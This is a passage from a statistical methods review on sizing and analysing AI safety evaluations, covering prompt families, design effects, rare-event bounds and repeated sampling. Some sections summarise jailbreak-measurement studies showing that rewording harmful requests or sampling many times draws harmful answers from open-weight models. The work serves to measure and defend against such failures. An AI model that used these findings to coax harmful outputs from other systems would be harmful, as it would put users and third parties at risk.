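Testing only the topic set with the larger gap, medical or weapons, has a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, which falls to 5% if the final test uses a level of 2.53%. These rates are simple enough to check by hand. If the rate rises from 2% to 4% in both sets, this rule needs about 1,630 unrelated prompts per model, compared with 1,139 for a single test of all the prompts together. If the rate rises only in the weapons set, the rule needs about 2,700. The evaluator should therefore simulate several kinds of change and choose a sample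 size large enough for the least favourable one they want to detect.

Step 6 also needs a range of conditions, because the evaluator learns the true base rate and ICC only from the run. The level that gives 5% at a base rate of 2% and an ICC of 0.10 may give 8% at a lower base rate or with more grouping. The 5% guarantee therefore holds only for the simulated conditions, whereas a permutation test takes the grouping from the data. The method also cannot handle judgment that no one can write as code, so an evaluator who intends to read the transcripts and see what stands out needs splitting or new prompts.

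### What each design leaves open

The table gives the number of prompts needed to detect the rise from 2% to 4% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. The last column multiplies this number by the design effect of 2.9, an adjustment that is approximate for the designs that stop early or select a test.

| Design | What the analyst can postpone | Prompts per model | With families of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
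| One planned test | Nothing | 1,139 | 3,301 |
| Bonferroni, five tests | Which of the listed tests to report | 1,694 | 4,911 |
| Min-p permutation, five tests with correlations of 0.5 | The same | about 1,630 | about 4,730 |
| Exploring half, confirming half | Test, outcome, grading rule and exclusions, with no list | 2,278, if exploration finds the right test | 6,602 |
| Hidden model labels | Test, thresholds, exclusions and sample size, as far as pooled results can guide them | 1,139 | 3,301 |
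| Combination test, two batches | Second test and its sample size, after seeing the first batch with labels | about 1,200 if nothing changes | about 3,500 |
| E-value, fixed size | Significance level, and whether to add prompts later | about 1,970 | about 5,710 |
| E-value, checked continuously | Significance level and stopping time | at most about 1,520 | at most about 4,410 |
| Simulated rule, larger of two gaps | Which topic set to test, by a rule fixed in code | about 1,630 if both sets change | about 4,720 |

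## Simulations and resampled results: how well the planning formulas hold

The formulas that give the prompt counts for all these designs assume that the evaluator knows the ICC and has many prompt families. Researchers can check the formulas by repeating the evaluation thousands of times, on artificial data or on samples redrawn from a large set of real results, and comparing the outcomes with the predictions.

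### The same 100 problems from fewer templates

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict, before a run, how much grouping problems into families would weaken an evaluation. The main dataset, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems built from templates. Each template produces a family of variants that differ in details such as names and numbers. Qiu used 20 variants of each of 250 templates and ran a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 64 times on each variant. Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations of each design from the graded answers, all with 100 problems, 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels.

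The model's score on the full store is known, so Qiu could calculate the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained it, which is called coverage. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the score varied between evaluations.

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 points | 99% |
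| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula does not account for templates. A reader who saw only the score and its interval could not tell the first design from the last. With 10 templates, the scores of two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points.

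Qiu then tried to predict this loss of precision from separate data. GSM-Symbolic derives its templates from 100 original questions. Qiu estimated the ICC from the templates of 15 questions and measured the actual spread on the other 85, repeating this for 20 random splits. The median ICC was 0.74. The design effect formula gives a standard deviation with 10 templates that is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times that with 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52, so the prediction was 21% too low.

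### Drawing from a finite pool

The formula underestimated the ratio because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. In the held-out data, the design with 100 templates used 40 of the 85 available at one difficulty level and 30 of the 40 at another. Two evaluations that each use three quarters of a pool share most of their templates, so their scores differ less than the formula predicts. This overlap made the baseline unusually steady and the ratio larger.

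Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If an evaluator draws F of a pool's T families and m of the N prompts in each, the variance of the score is

variance = (1 - F/T) × B/F + (1 - m/N) × W/(Fm) + R/(Fm)

where B is the variance between families, W the variance between prompts within a family, and R the variance between repeated responses to a prompt. The first term disappears when the evaluator uses every family. With this correction, Qiu's median prediction was 3.49, almost exactly the measured 3.52. Individual splits were less accurate, with errors between -13% and +16%.

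The correction suits a claim about the pool itself, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. If an evaluator draws 166 of a suite's 200 families and makes a claim only about that suite, the correction removes 83% of the between-family term. The correction does not apply to a claim about prompts nobody has written yet, so the running example still needs its 166 families per model. For the same reason, Qiu advises an evaluator with 10 templates from a much larger pool to widen the ordinary interval by a factor of 2.8, not 3.5.

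Qiu's results also confirm that adding rewordings soon stops helping. With 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from 5 to 10 reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. At the running example's ICC of 0.10, the same change would reduce it by about 18%, so the mathematics data are an extreme case.

### Using earlier models as the pilot

Existing results from other models on the same test can serve as a pilot without new runs. Qiu tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, using the public results of 129 submitted systems. In each trial, Qiu estimated the ICC and the variances from 10 randomly chosen systems, then used them to predict how much the results of a 40-task evaluation of the other 119 would vary if the tasks came from only a few repositories.

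| How the 40 tasks were drawn | Predicted standard deviation, relative to 40 random tasks | Median measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Three earlier systems gave nearly as good a prediction as ten. Without the finite-pool correction, the predictions would have been 25% to 35% too high, because these designs used much of the pool. The first design, for instance, used eight of the 10 repositories that had at least five tasks.

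The measured ratio implies that 40 tasks from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small repositories then counted as much as large ones. A larger sample drawn the same way would not remove that bias.

These predictions are for a typical system. The ICC was between 0.007 and 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems, which at 20 tasks per repository means design effects from 1.1 to 2.4. An evaluator who plans from old models could therefore choose half or twice as many prompts as a new model needs. Qiu suggests planning with the earlier value and estimating the new model's own ICC after the run. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median ICC fell from 0.034 to 0.012, so an evaluator who fixes the mix of easy and hard prompts may need fewer families.

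The mathematics data show that an ICC can carry over to new questions for the same model, and the programming data show that it can carry over to new systems on the same tasks. A developer who tests a new model on new prompts needs the ICC to carry over to both at once, which Qiu did not test.

### When the prediction fails or misleads

The method worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The closest safety measure is the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in 16 tries. Qiu found that the pilot's ICC for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61 across splits. Intervals widened by the pilot's design effect covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

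Qiu gives two possible reasons. The 16 attempts at each problem yield a single yes-or-no result, so a small pilot contains little information about how templates differ. The simple design effect may also omit parts of the sampling plan that matter more for this score, and Qiu had no finite-pool formula for pass@16 to check this. Increasing the pilot from 15 to 24 questions raised coverage only to 88% and 82%.

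An earlier version of the analysis made pass@16 look slightly better. Qiu had split the templates within each difficulty level without noticing that easy and hard templates came from the same questions, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the held-out data. After Qiu split by question, the single-attempt results hardly changed, but the pass@16 ICC fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and coverage with 10 templates fell from 80% to 76%. The new pilot also contained fewer distinct questions, which may explain some of the drop. Safety suites often consist of rewordings of seed requests, so the same mistake is easy to make with them if the data aren't split by seed.

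A successful prediction does not prove that prompts share a source, either. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has no templates, so Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty into 35 cells. When each evaluation took all the problems from 12 of these cells, the design effect formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, and the measured ratio was 2.87. The wider intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%. The extra variation came from some evaluations containing more hard problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every evaluation, ordinary intervals covered the truth 99% of the time.

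The ICC should describe the families that could have been different in another draw of the suite, such as the scenarios within each topic. The formula can be applied to any grouping that explains variance, but if a safety suite has fixed shares of medical and weapons prompts, the difference between those topics adds nothing to the uncertainty. An ICC calculated across topics would then lead the evaluator to collect prompts they don't need.

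### Confidence intervals with few families

After a run, an evaluator can allow for grouping in two ways. One is to widen the ordinary interval using an ICC from a pilot. The other is to use only the evaluation's own data, for example by resampling whole families, a method called the cluster bootstrap. It draws families from the evaluated set at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. The range of recalculated scores gives the interval. Qiu compared the two methods for nominal 95% intervals:

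| Evaluation | Widened with a pilot ICC | Resampling the evaluated families |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 50 templates | 93–98% | 97% |
| Mathematics, 20 templates | 93–98% | 93% |
| Mathematics, 10 templates | 93% | 85% |
| Programming, 8 repositories | 94–95% | 91% |
| Programming, 4 repositories | 94–95% | 82% |
| Programming, 2 repositories | 94% | 53% |
| Programming, 1 repository | 94–95% | 0% |

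The last row is the simplest to explain. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks and gives the same score, so the interval has zero width. With two repositories, half of the resamples contain only one of them, and the data hold almost no information about how repositories differ, so that information comes from the pilot instead.

Economists had already studied this problem by simulation in *Bootstrap-based improvements for inference with clustered errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008). Qiu cites that paper for the finding that clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. The error can be calculated for a paired comparison whose families are equal in size and have roughly normal average differences. Miller's clustered standard error with the usual 1.96 threshold then gives a false-alarm rate of about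 15% with 5 families, 10% with 10 and 7% with 25. With 166 families, the excess over the nominal 5% is negligible.

In that case, the evaluator can restore the 5% rate by correcting the standard error for the number of families and using a threshold from the t distribution. The correction is less reliable when harmful outputs are rare, because most families then have no harmful responses, so the family averages are far from normally distributed.

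Cameron and colleagues proposed the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps the same families and randomly flips the signs of their residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values. Tests based on it are often much more accurate. But MacKinnon and Webb found that they too can fail badly when only a few clusters receive the treatment. An evaluator who adds a role-play instruction to only three families would face this risk even with 50 families in total.

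### How large a pilot must be

An ICC estimated from a pilot can correct an interval only if the estimate is accurate. Medical researchers who assign treatments to whole hospitals or general practices face the same problem. In *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023) note that small differences in the ICC change the required sample size considerably, and that the available estimates often come from studies with few clusters. They instead combine expert judgement with a statistical model of the ICC.

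In *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, Eldridge and colleagues (2016) used simulations and found, according to Qiu's summary, that pilots are usually too small to estimate the ICC precisely enough to set the size of the main trial. Their advice on pilot size can be misread as a way to get a precise ICC estimate. The trial protocol *Evaluation of a transdiagnostic mental health intervention in German primary care* cites them for a pilot of 23 clusters with five patients each, but that size only keeps the error in an estimated rate below 10 percentage points at an ICC of 0.05.

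Real pilots often have fewer clusters. The tutorial *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports an average of 8 clusters with 32 people each, and states that such pilots can estimate a proportion only to within 20 percentage points at an ICC of 0.10. The design effect formula gives about 12 points for the whole pilot and 18 for one of two equal arms, so the tutorial's figure is somewhat cautious, but even 12 points is too imprecise for many purposes.

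In the running example, a pilot with 15 families of 20 prompts would estimate an ICC of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.05, if the outcomes were roughly normal. The estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so the planned sample size could range from 57 to 274 families per model, when 166 are needed.

The problem is worse when harmful outputs are rare. At a rate of 2%, the pilot's 300 responses would include about six harmful ones. If the families' rates follow the beta distribution used earlier for simulation, these would typically come from only three families, and about 4% of pilots would contain no harmful responses, leaving the evaluator with no estimate of the ICC.

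Qiu found that 15 questions were enough for the mathematics data, but the outcomes in those data were common and each problem had 16 attempts. With only six questions, the errors ranged from -38% to +20%. The 15-question pilot also took 2,560 model runs, more than the 1,600 needed for a 100-problem evaluation. A pilot of that size makes sense only if the evaluator can reuse the ICC in later evaluations. Otherwise, estimating the ICC from earlier models' results takes less computation.

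### Using a preliminary test to choose the main one

Many analysts check an assumption on the data and use the result to choose the main test. These checks often use the group labels, so the guarantee for choices made from pooled, unlabelled results does not cover them.

#### Checking for normality

In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) simulated one of the most common checks. The analyst first uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to look for departures from a normal distribution. If it finds none, the analyst runs a t test, which compares the two groups' means and assumes normal data. Otherwise the analyst runs the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the groups using ranks.

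Rochon and colleagues drew two groups of 10 to 50 values each from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a false alarm. The table gives the results for groups of 30 when the analyst applies the check at the 5% level to the residuals (each value minus its group's mean).

| True distribution | False alarms of the t test, after passing the check | False alarms of the rank test, after failing it | False alarms of the whole procedure |
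|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 61.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Uniform (flat) | 13.3% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| Normal | 5.1% | 7.1% | 5.1% |

The 61.1% has little effect on the total because skewed samples of this size very rarely pass the check. The few that do are unrepresentative, and the t test often gives false alarms on them. Without the check, the t test had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% on the same skewed distribution. Rochon and colleagues conclude that the check does little harm in practice but is also unnecessary. The last column matters to an evaluator who repeats the procedure many times, while the first column matters to a reader who knows that the data passed the check and has good reason to think they are skewed.

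The check can still make a power calculation wrong. When one exponential group had twice the mean of the other, with 30 values in each, the t test alone had 72% power. The two-stage procedure had 61%, the same as the rank test, because the check nearly always led to the rank test. An evaluator who planned a comparison of skewed classifier scores around the t test could lose power in the same way.

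Checks for equal variances perform worse. Rochon and colleagues cite simulations by Zimmerman, who concluded that choosing between the equal-variance and unequal-variance t tests after looking at the sample protects neither the significance level nor the power.

#### Checking for carryover

The best-known failure comes from crossover trials, in which every patient receives both treatments, half in one order and half in the other. Each patient serves as their own control, which makes the comparison precise, but the first treatment may still be working when the second begins. Statisticians used to test whether this carryover differed between the two orders. If the difference was significant, they compared the groups on the first period alone; otherwise, they used both periods.

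In 1989, Freeman showed that the long-run error rates of this procedure exceed the stated level even when there is no carryover. With carryover they are far higher, and a larger trial makes the problem worse because it appears at smaller amounts of carryover. Freeman treated the variances as known. In *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, Kabaila and Giri (2008) describe this as a large-sample analysis and say that statisticians now widely accept Freeman's conclusion.

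Senn (2020) illustrates the result in *Testing Times* with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect or carryover. The two-period test gave 50 false alarms when used alone and the first-period test gave 53, as expected at the 5% level. The two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test, run at the customary 10% level, was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period test was also significant in 48 of those.

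The first-period test and the carryover test use much of the same information, and in Senn's simulation their statistics had a correlation of 0.92. If one group happens to contain sicker patients, the imbalance can produce a significant carryover result, which leads the analyst to use the first-period test, the one that the imbalance distorts most. The normality check is safer because it uses the shape of the residuals, which is independent of the t statistic when the data are normal. An evaluator who wants to check an assumption first can ask whether the same chance variation in the sample would affect both the check and the main test.

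*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) extends Freeman's result to survey experiments. One calculation is based on a study in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. The two-stage 95% interval covers the true effect 92.4% of the time if carryover is the same in both orders, but only 43.3% of the time if carryover differs by 0.19 points.

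The check also has low power. In that study, it has 80% power only for a carryover difference of at least 0.34 points, whereas the first answers alone can detect a treatment effect of 0.20. A study large enough for a reliable check may therefore not need the second answers. Liu and Zhang recommend using subject knowledge to argue that carryover is small, then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. In eight papers they reanalysed, this threshold averaged 1.17 times the estimated effect, while the apparent carryover averaged 0.35 times the effect.

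The procedure has not disappeared. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports still encountering it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

AI evaluations can have carryover too, when one judge grades both models' responses in a single conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 language models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. A shift of that size in a harmfulness grade would be larger than the rise in the running example. But verdicts on clearly bad items barely moved, and verdicts on items the models were unsure about moved about twice as much as the others. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which removes the problem without a preliminary test.

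### Small samples and automated graders

Some evaluations are too small for the standard formulas even when the prompts are unrelated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints* that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable at such sizes. Rare harmful outputs require even more prompts. With 100 unrelated prompts and a true rate of 2%, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of runs have no harmful responses, which gives an interval of zero width. With 500 prompts, coverage is about 93%.

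Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's evalstats package automatically selects an interval and a test based on the data type, sample size and design. None of these depends on which model did better, so choosing this way should not favour a significant result.

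The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. At a harmful-output rate of 2%, 15 unrelated prompts have a 74% chance of producing no harmful responses, so anyone evaluating rare outputs needs a much higher minimum.

Arawjo also simulated what happens when researchers run tests directly on a language model judge's scores. The false-alarm rate rises, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores the risk is greatest when the judge agrees with humans almost perfectly. This is probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small systematic bias statistically significant. More prompts would make this worse. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a small subset of the responses and the analyst uses their grades to estimate and remove the judge's bias. None of the sample-size formulas above accounts for this additional human grading.

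### Measured ICCs and harmful outputs

The studies above provide some measured ICCs to compare with the 0.10 assumed in the running example. Temkit adds one from a task closer to safety work, since a third of the test items were comments for a moderator to judge. This ICC measures how similar the shifts in the judges' verdicts were within an item. Temkit had 8,387 measurements from only 63 items, and calculated that they were worth about 870 independent measurements.

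| Source of the ICC | What forms a family | ICC | Families of 20 per model in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks, typical system (Qiu) | Repository | 0.034 | 94 |
| Shifts in judges' verdicts (Temkit) | Item judged | 0.066 | 129 |
| Assumed in the running example | Related prompts | 0.10 | 166 |
| Mathematics problems (Qiu) | Template | 0.74 | 858 |

Health trials often have even lower values, many of them below 0.03 according to *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*. But patients who share a doctor are less alike than twenty rewordings of one request.

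The last row of the table overstates the problem for an evaluator who collects one response per prompt. Qiu's ICC of 0.74 is for success rates averaged over 16 attempts. Averaging removes most of the random variation between attempts, so single responses to the same problems would have a lower ICC.

None of these values measures harmful-output rates or comes from an outcome that occurs 2% of the time. If a model refuses nearly everything, its few failures may be scattered across unrelated prompts, which would give a low ICC, or concentrated in one scenario that its safety training missed, which would give a high one. The mathematics and programming results cannot show which is more common. Evaluators could find out by reporting the ICC and family sizes alongside the harmful-output rate, which would also help the next evaluator decide how many families to write.

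## Repeated sampling: planning for harmful outputs that are rare

The running example's rates of 2% and 4% are high for the most serious harms. For those harms, a developer may want to show that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a run of ordinary size will often contain no harmful responses. The normal approximation behind the earlier formulas fails when harmful responses are this rare, so the evaluator has to calculate directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of harmful responses.

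### When no harmful output appears

If each of n independent responses has probability p of being harmful, the chance that none of them is harmful is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic discussion. They stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 responses with no failures.

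Grouping weakens this bound. If 3,000 prompts come in 150 families of 20 with an ICC of 0.10, the design effect of 2.9 reduces them to about 1,034 effective prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.29%. Kaur calls using the effective number of prompts in this way a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harmful-output rate drawn from a beta distribution. That model gives a bound of about 0.18%. For a run with no failures, the design effect is always conservative because it includes the extra variance from families with several failures. To reduce the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 8,700 prompts by the design effect and 5,520 by the beta-binomial model.

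Both calculations assume a value for the ICC, which the evaluator cannot estimate from a run with no harmful outputs because there is no variance to divide between and within families. The result fits equally well with rare failures scattered over all scenarios and with failures concentrated in a few scenarios that the sample missed. The 150 families give a bound of 0.1% if the ICC is 0, but 2% if it is 1, because each family then counts as only one observation. The evaluator therefore has to take the ICC from earlier data or assume a high one.

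### Allowing a few failures

A rule that allows no failures rejects many good models. Suppose a developer's threshold is 0.1% and the model's true rate is 0.02%, five times lower. In 3,000 responses, this model has a 45% chance of at least one failure. Manufacturers solve the same problem with acceptance sampling, which fixes how many items in a batch to inspect and how many defects to allow. Each plan in the table has about a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly 0.1%.

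| Failures allowed | Independent responses | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.02% | Chance of passing at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 87% | 39% |

The chance of passing is the power of a test whose null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 0.1%. To reach 80% power for the model with a rate of 0.02%, the evaluator has to allow two failures and collect more than twice as many responses. A model whose rate is half the threshold will usually fail the test under any of these plans. When prompts are grouped, failures also tend to cluster, so a single bad scenario can produce all the failures the plan allows.

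The 5% holds only if the evaluator sets the number of allowed failures beforehand. Suppose they run 3,000 responses, see two failures and then decide that two are acceptable. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has two or fewer failures in 3,000 responses 42% of the time. Extending the run also raises the chance of passing above 5%, though it looks more respectable. If the evaluator continues to 4,750 responses after one failure and to 6,300 after a second, a model at the threshold has three chances to pass and does so about 9% of the time.

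An evaluator who wants the option to extend the test can plan for it before testing by splitting the 5% error rate between two stages. The model passes if it has no failures in about 3,690 responses, or at most one in a total of about 5,570. Under this plan, a model with a failure rate of 0.02% passes about 72% of the time.

If failures occur unexpectedly, the evaluator can still report an upper bound on the failure rate given the observed count, which requires no allowance. Two failures in 3,000 independent responses give a 95% bound of 0.21%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates such bounds at 90% confidence. With 500 trials, the bound is 0.5% after no failures, 1.8% after five and 3.1% after ten.

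### New prompts or more samples of the same prompts

An evaluator who can afford T responses in total may spend them on T different prompts, or collect K responses to each of T/K prompts. Miller's two-part variance formula then becomes

variance of the average rate = (K × V_between + V_within) / T

where V_between is the variance between prompts and V_within the average variance within a prompt. Only the first term depends on K, so one response per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a statistic of the same form, on the assumption that new independent prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

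The loss from repetition can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on the measured variances. Always adding new items worked until there were none left, and then the error stopped falling.

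If 3,000 responses to one prompt are all safe, the rate of harmful responses to that prompt is probably below 0.1%, but the result doesn't show how the model responds to other prompts. One safe response to each of 3,000 prompts bounds the average rate across prompts, although a few similar prompts outside the sample could still produce harmful responses half the time.

Published results sometimes mix the two. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response matters more to users, but it is missing. Each of the four prompts could have had one to five harmful responses, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

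### "On average" and "at least once"

The Claude 2 figure counts a prompt as a failure if any of its responses is harmful. If each response to a prompt has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent samples is 1 - (1 - p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a rate of 1% per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent 50 harmful requests, without rewording them, to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. Their language-model grader marked none of the requests as successful with one response each and half as successful with 100 responses each, though some of the outputs marked successful were incoherent or off topic.

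The at-least-once rate depends on both the average rate and how the risk is spread over prompts. The table covers the rise from 2% to 4% when each model has its own unrelated prompts and gives ten responses to each. The last two columns show how many prompts per model are needed for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level.

| How the risk is spread | Prompts with at least one harmful response in ten, old and new model | Prompts needed to compare average rates | Prompts needed to compare at-least-once rates |
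|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has the same rate | 18.3% and 33.5% | 114 | 127 |
| Rates follow a beta distribution, with an ICC of 0.10 for repeated responses | 13.1% and 24.7% | 217 | 176 |
| A few prompts always fail, the rest never do | 2% and 4% | 1,139 | 1,139 |

An evaluator who plans 127 prompts for the at-least-once outcome, expecting an even spread, has only about 66% power if the middle row is true and about 15% if the last row is. Switching from one outcome to the other after the run can raise or lower the power, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the original calculation.

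Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the conclusion. Feng, Liu and colleagues (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, 2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that succeeded less often on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) liken comparing single-attempt and many-attempt rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample does not make such a comparison fair. The plan should therefore specify the number of attempts along with the grading rule.

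### Ten thousand responses per prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct measurement of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, and once more with "greedy" decoding, always choosing the most likely next word. An automated grader scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

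| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Of the models in the second and third rows, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

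Angell and colleagues report that some requests produce harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. Even a run of that size often misses such cases. If a request produces harmful output at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 samples will be harmful.

Grader errors also accumulate over repeated samples. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even if every response were safe. The Olmo result suggests that the real error rate is lower, because more than about 2 errors per 100,000 responses, spread evenly, would have pushed Olmo's failure rate above 17.9%. At that rate, errors could explain most of the Olmo figure but not Llama's 74%, unless the grader makes more mistakes on Llama's responses.

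Ordinary rewording changed the risk of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, then estimated the risk for each rewording. They checked the result on 100 requests by sampling 100 new responses to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at least once to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest rewording. Even 10,000 samples of one wording therefore give a poor estimate of the risk of another.

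They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they appear to have split the set by rewording, not by original request. That would create the same kind of overlap as in Qiu's first analysis, so the method may do worse on new subjects.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Few evaluators can collect three million responses per model. To predict an at-least-once rate from fewer, Feng and colleagues assume that the prompts' individual rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, as in the middle row of the earlier table. They collect n responses per prompt, count the harmful ones and choose the α and β that make those counts most likely. If P_n is the observed share of prompts with at least one harmful response in n, the predicted share for a larger number N is

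P_N ≈ 1 - (1 - P_n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of prompts fail at least once in 100 tries and α is 0.4. The predicted share for 1,000 tries is 1 - 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 76%. A small α means many prompts have almost no risk, so the share rises slowly. In tests with several attack methods, predictions of the share at 1,000 tries, made from 100 responses per prompt, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

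Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which can describe a set with a safe majority and a small risky group. They used five attempts at each mathematics or science question and measured the error against 80 attempts. On one set of competition problems, the average error for outcomes over 60 attempts was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 for a direct calculation. The statistical criterion for choosing the number of components selected a single beta distribution in 95% of cases, so the mixture seldom mattered. Direct unbiased estimates were better once the evaluator had at least as many attempts per question as the outcome required. With 30 questions and five attempts, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

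Tironi and colleagues did not test harmful outputs, and rare ones provide much less information for fitting the model. If 2% of responses are harmful, five responses to each of 30 prompts would include about three harmful ones, far too few to show the shape of a distribution. A Bayesian version relies on prior assumptions to make up for the missing data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeated its estimates under five beta priors and found that the choice of prior made a large difference on JailbreakBench, a safety test, when there were few samples.

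One fitted distribution predicts results for every number of attempts, so an evaluator can describe the whole curve without new data. If they test the difference between two models at whichever number of attempts shows the largest gap, they are choosing the test after seeing the results.

### Sampling from an altered model

Beta models pool information across prompts. To measure a tiny risk for one particular prompt, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw k responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

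estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model) × h

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, and that the alteration makes each harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Then 500 responses sampled from the altered model include about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is accurate to about 13%. Direct sampling would need more than 500,000 responses for the same accuracy.

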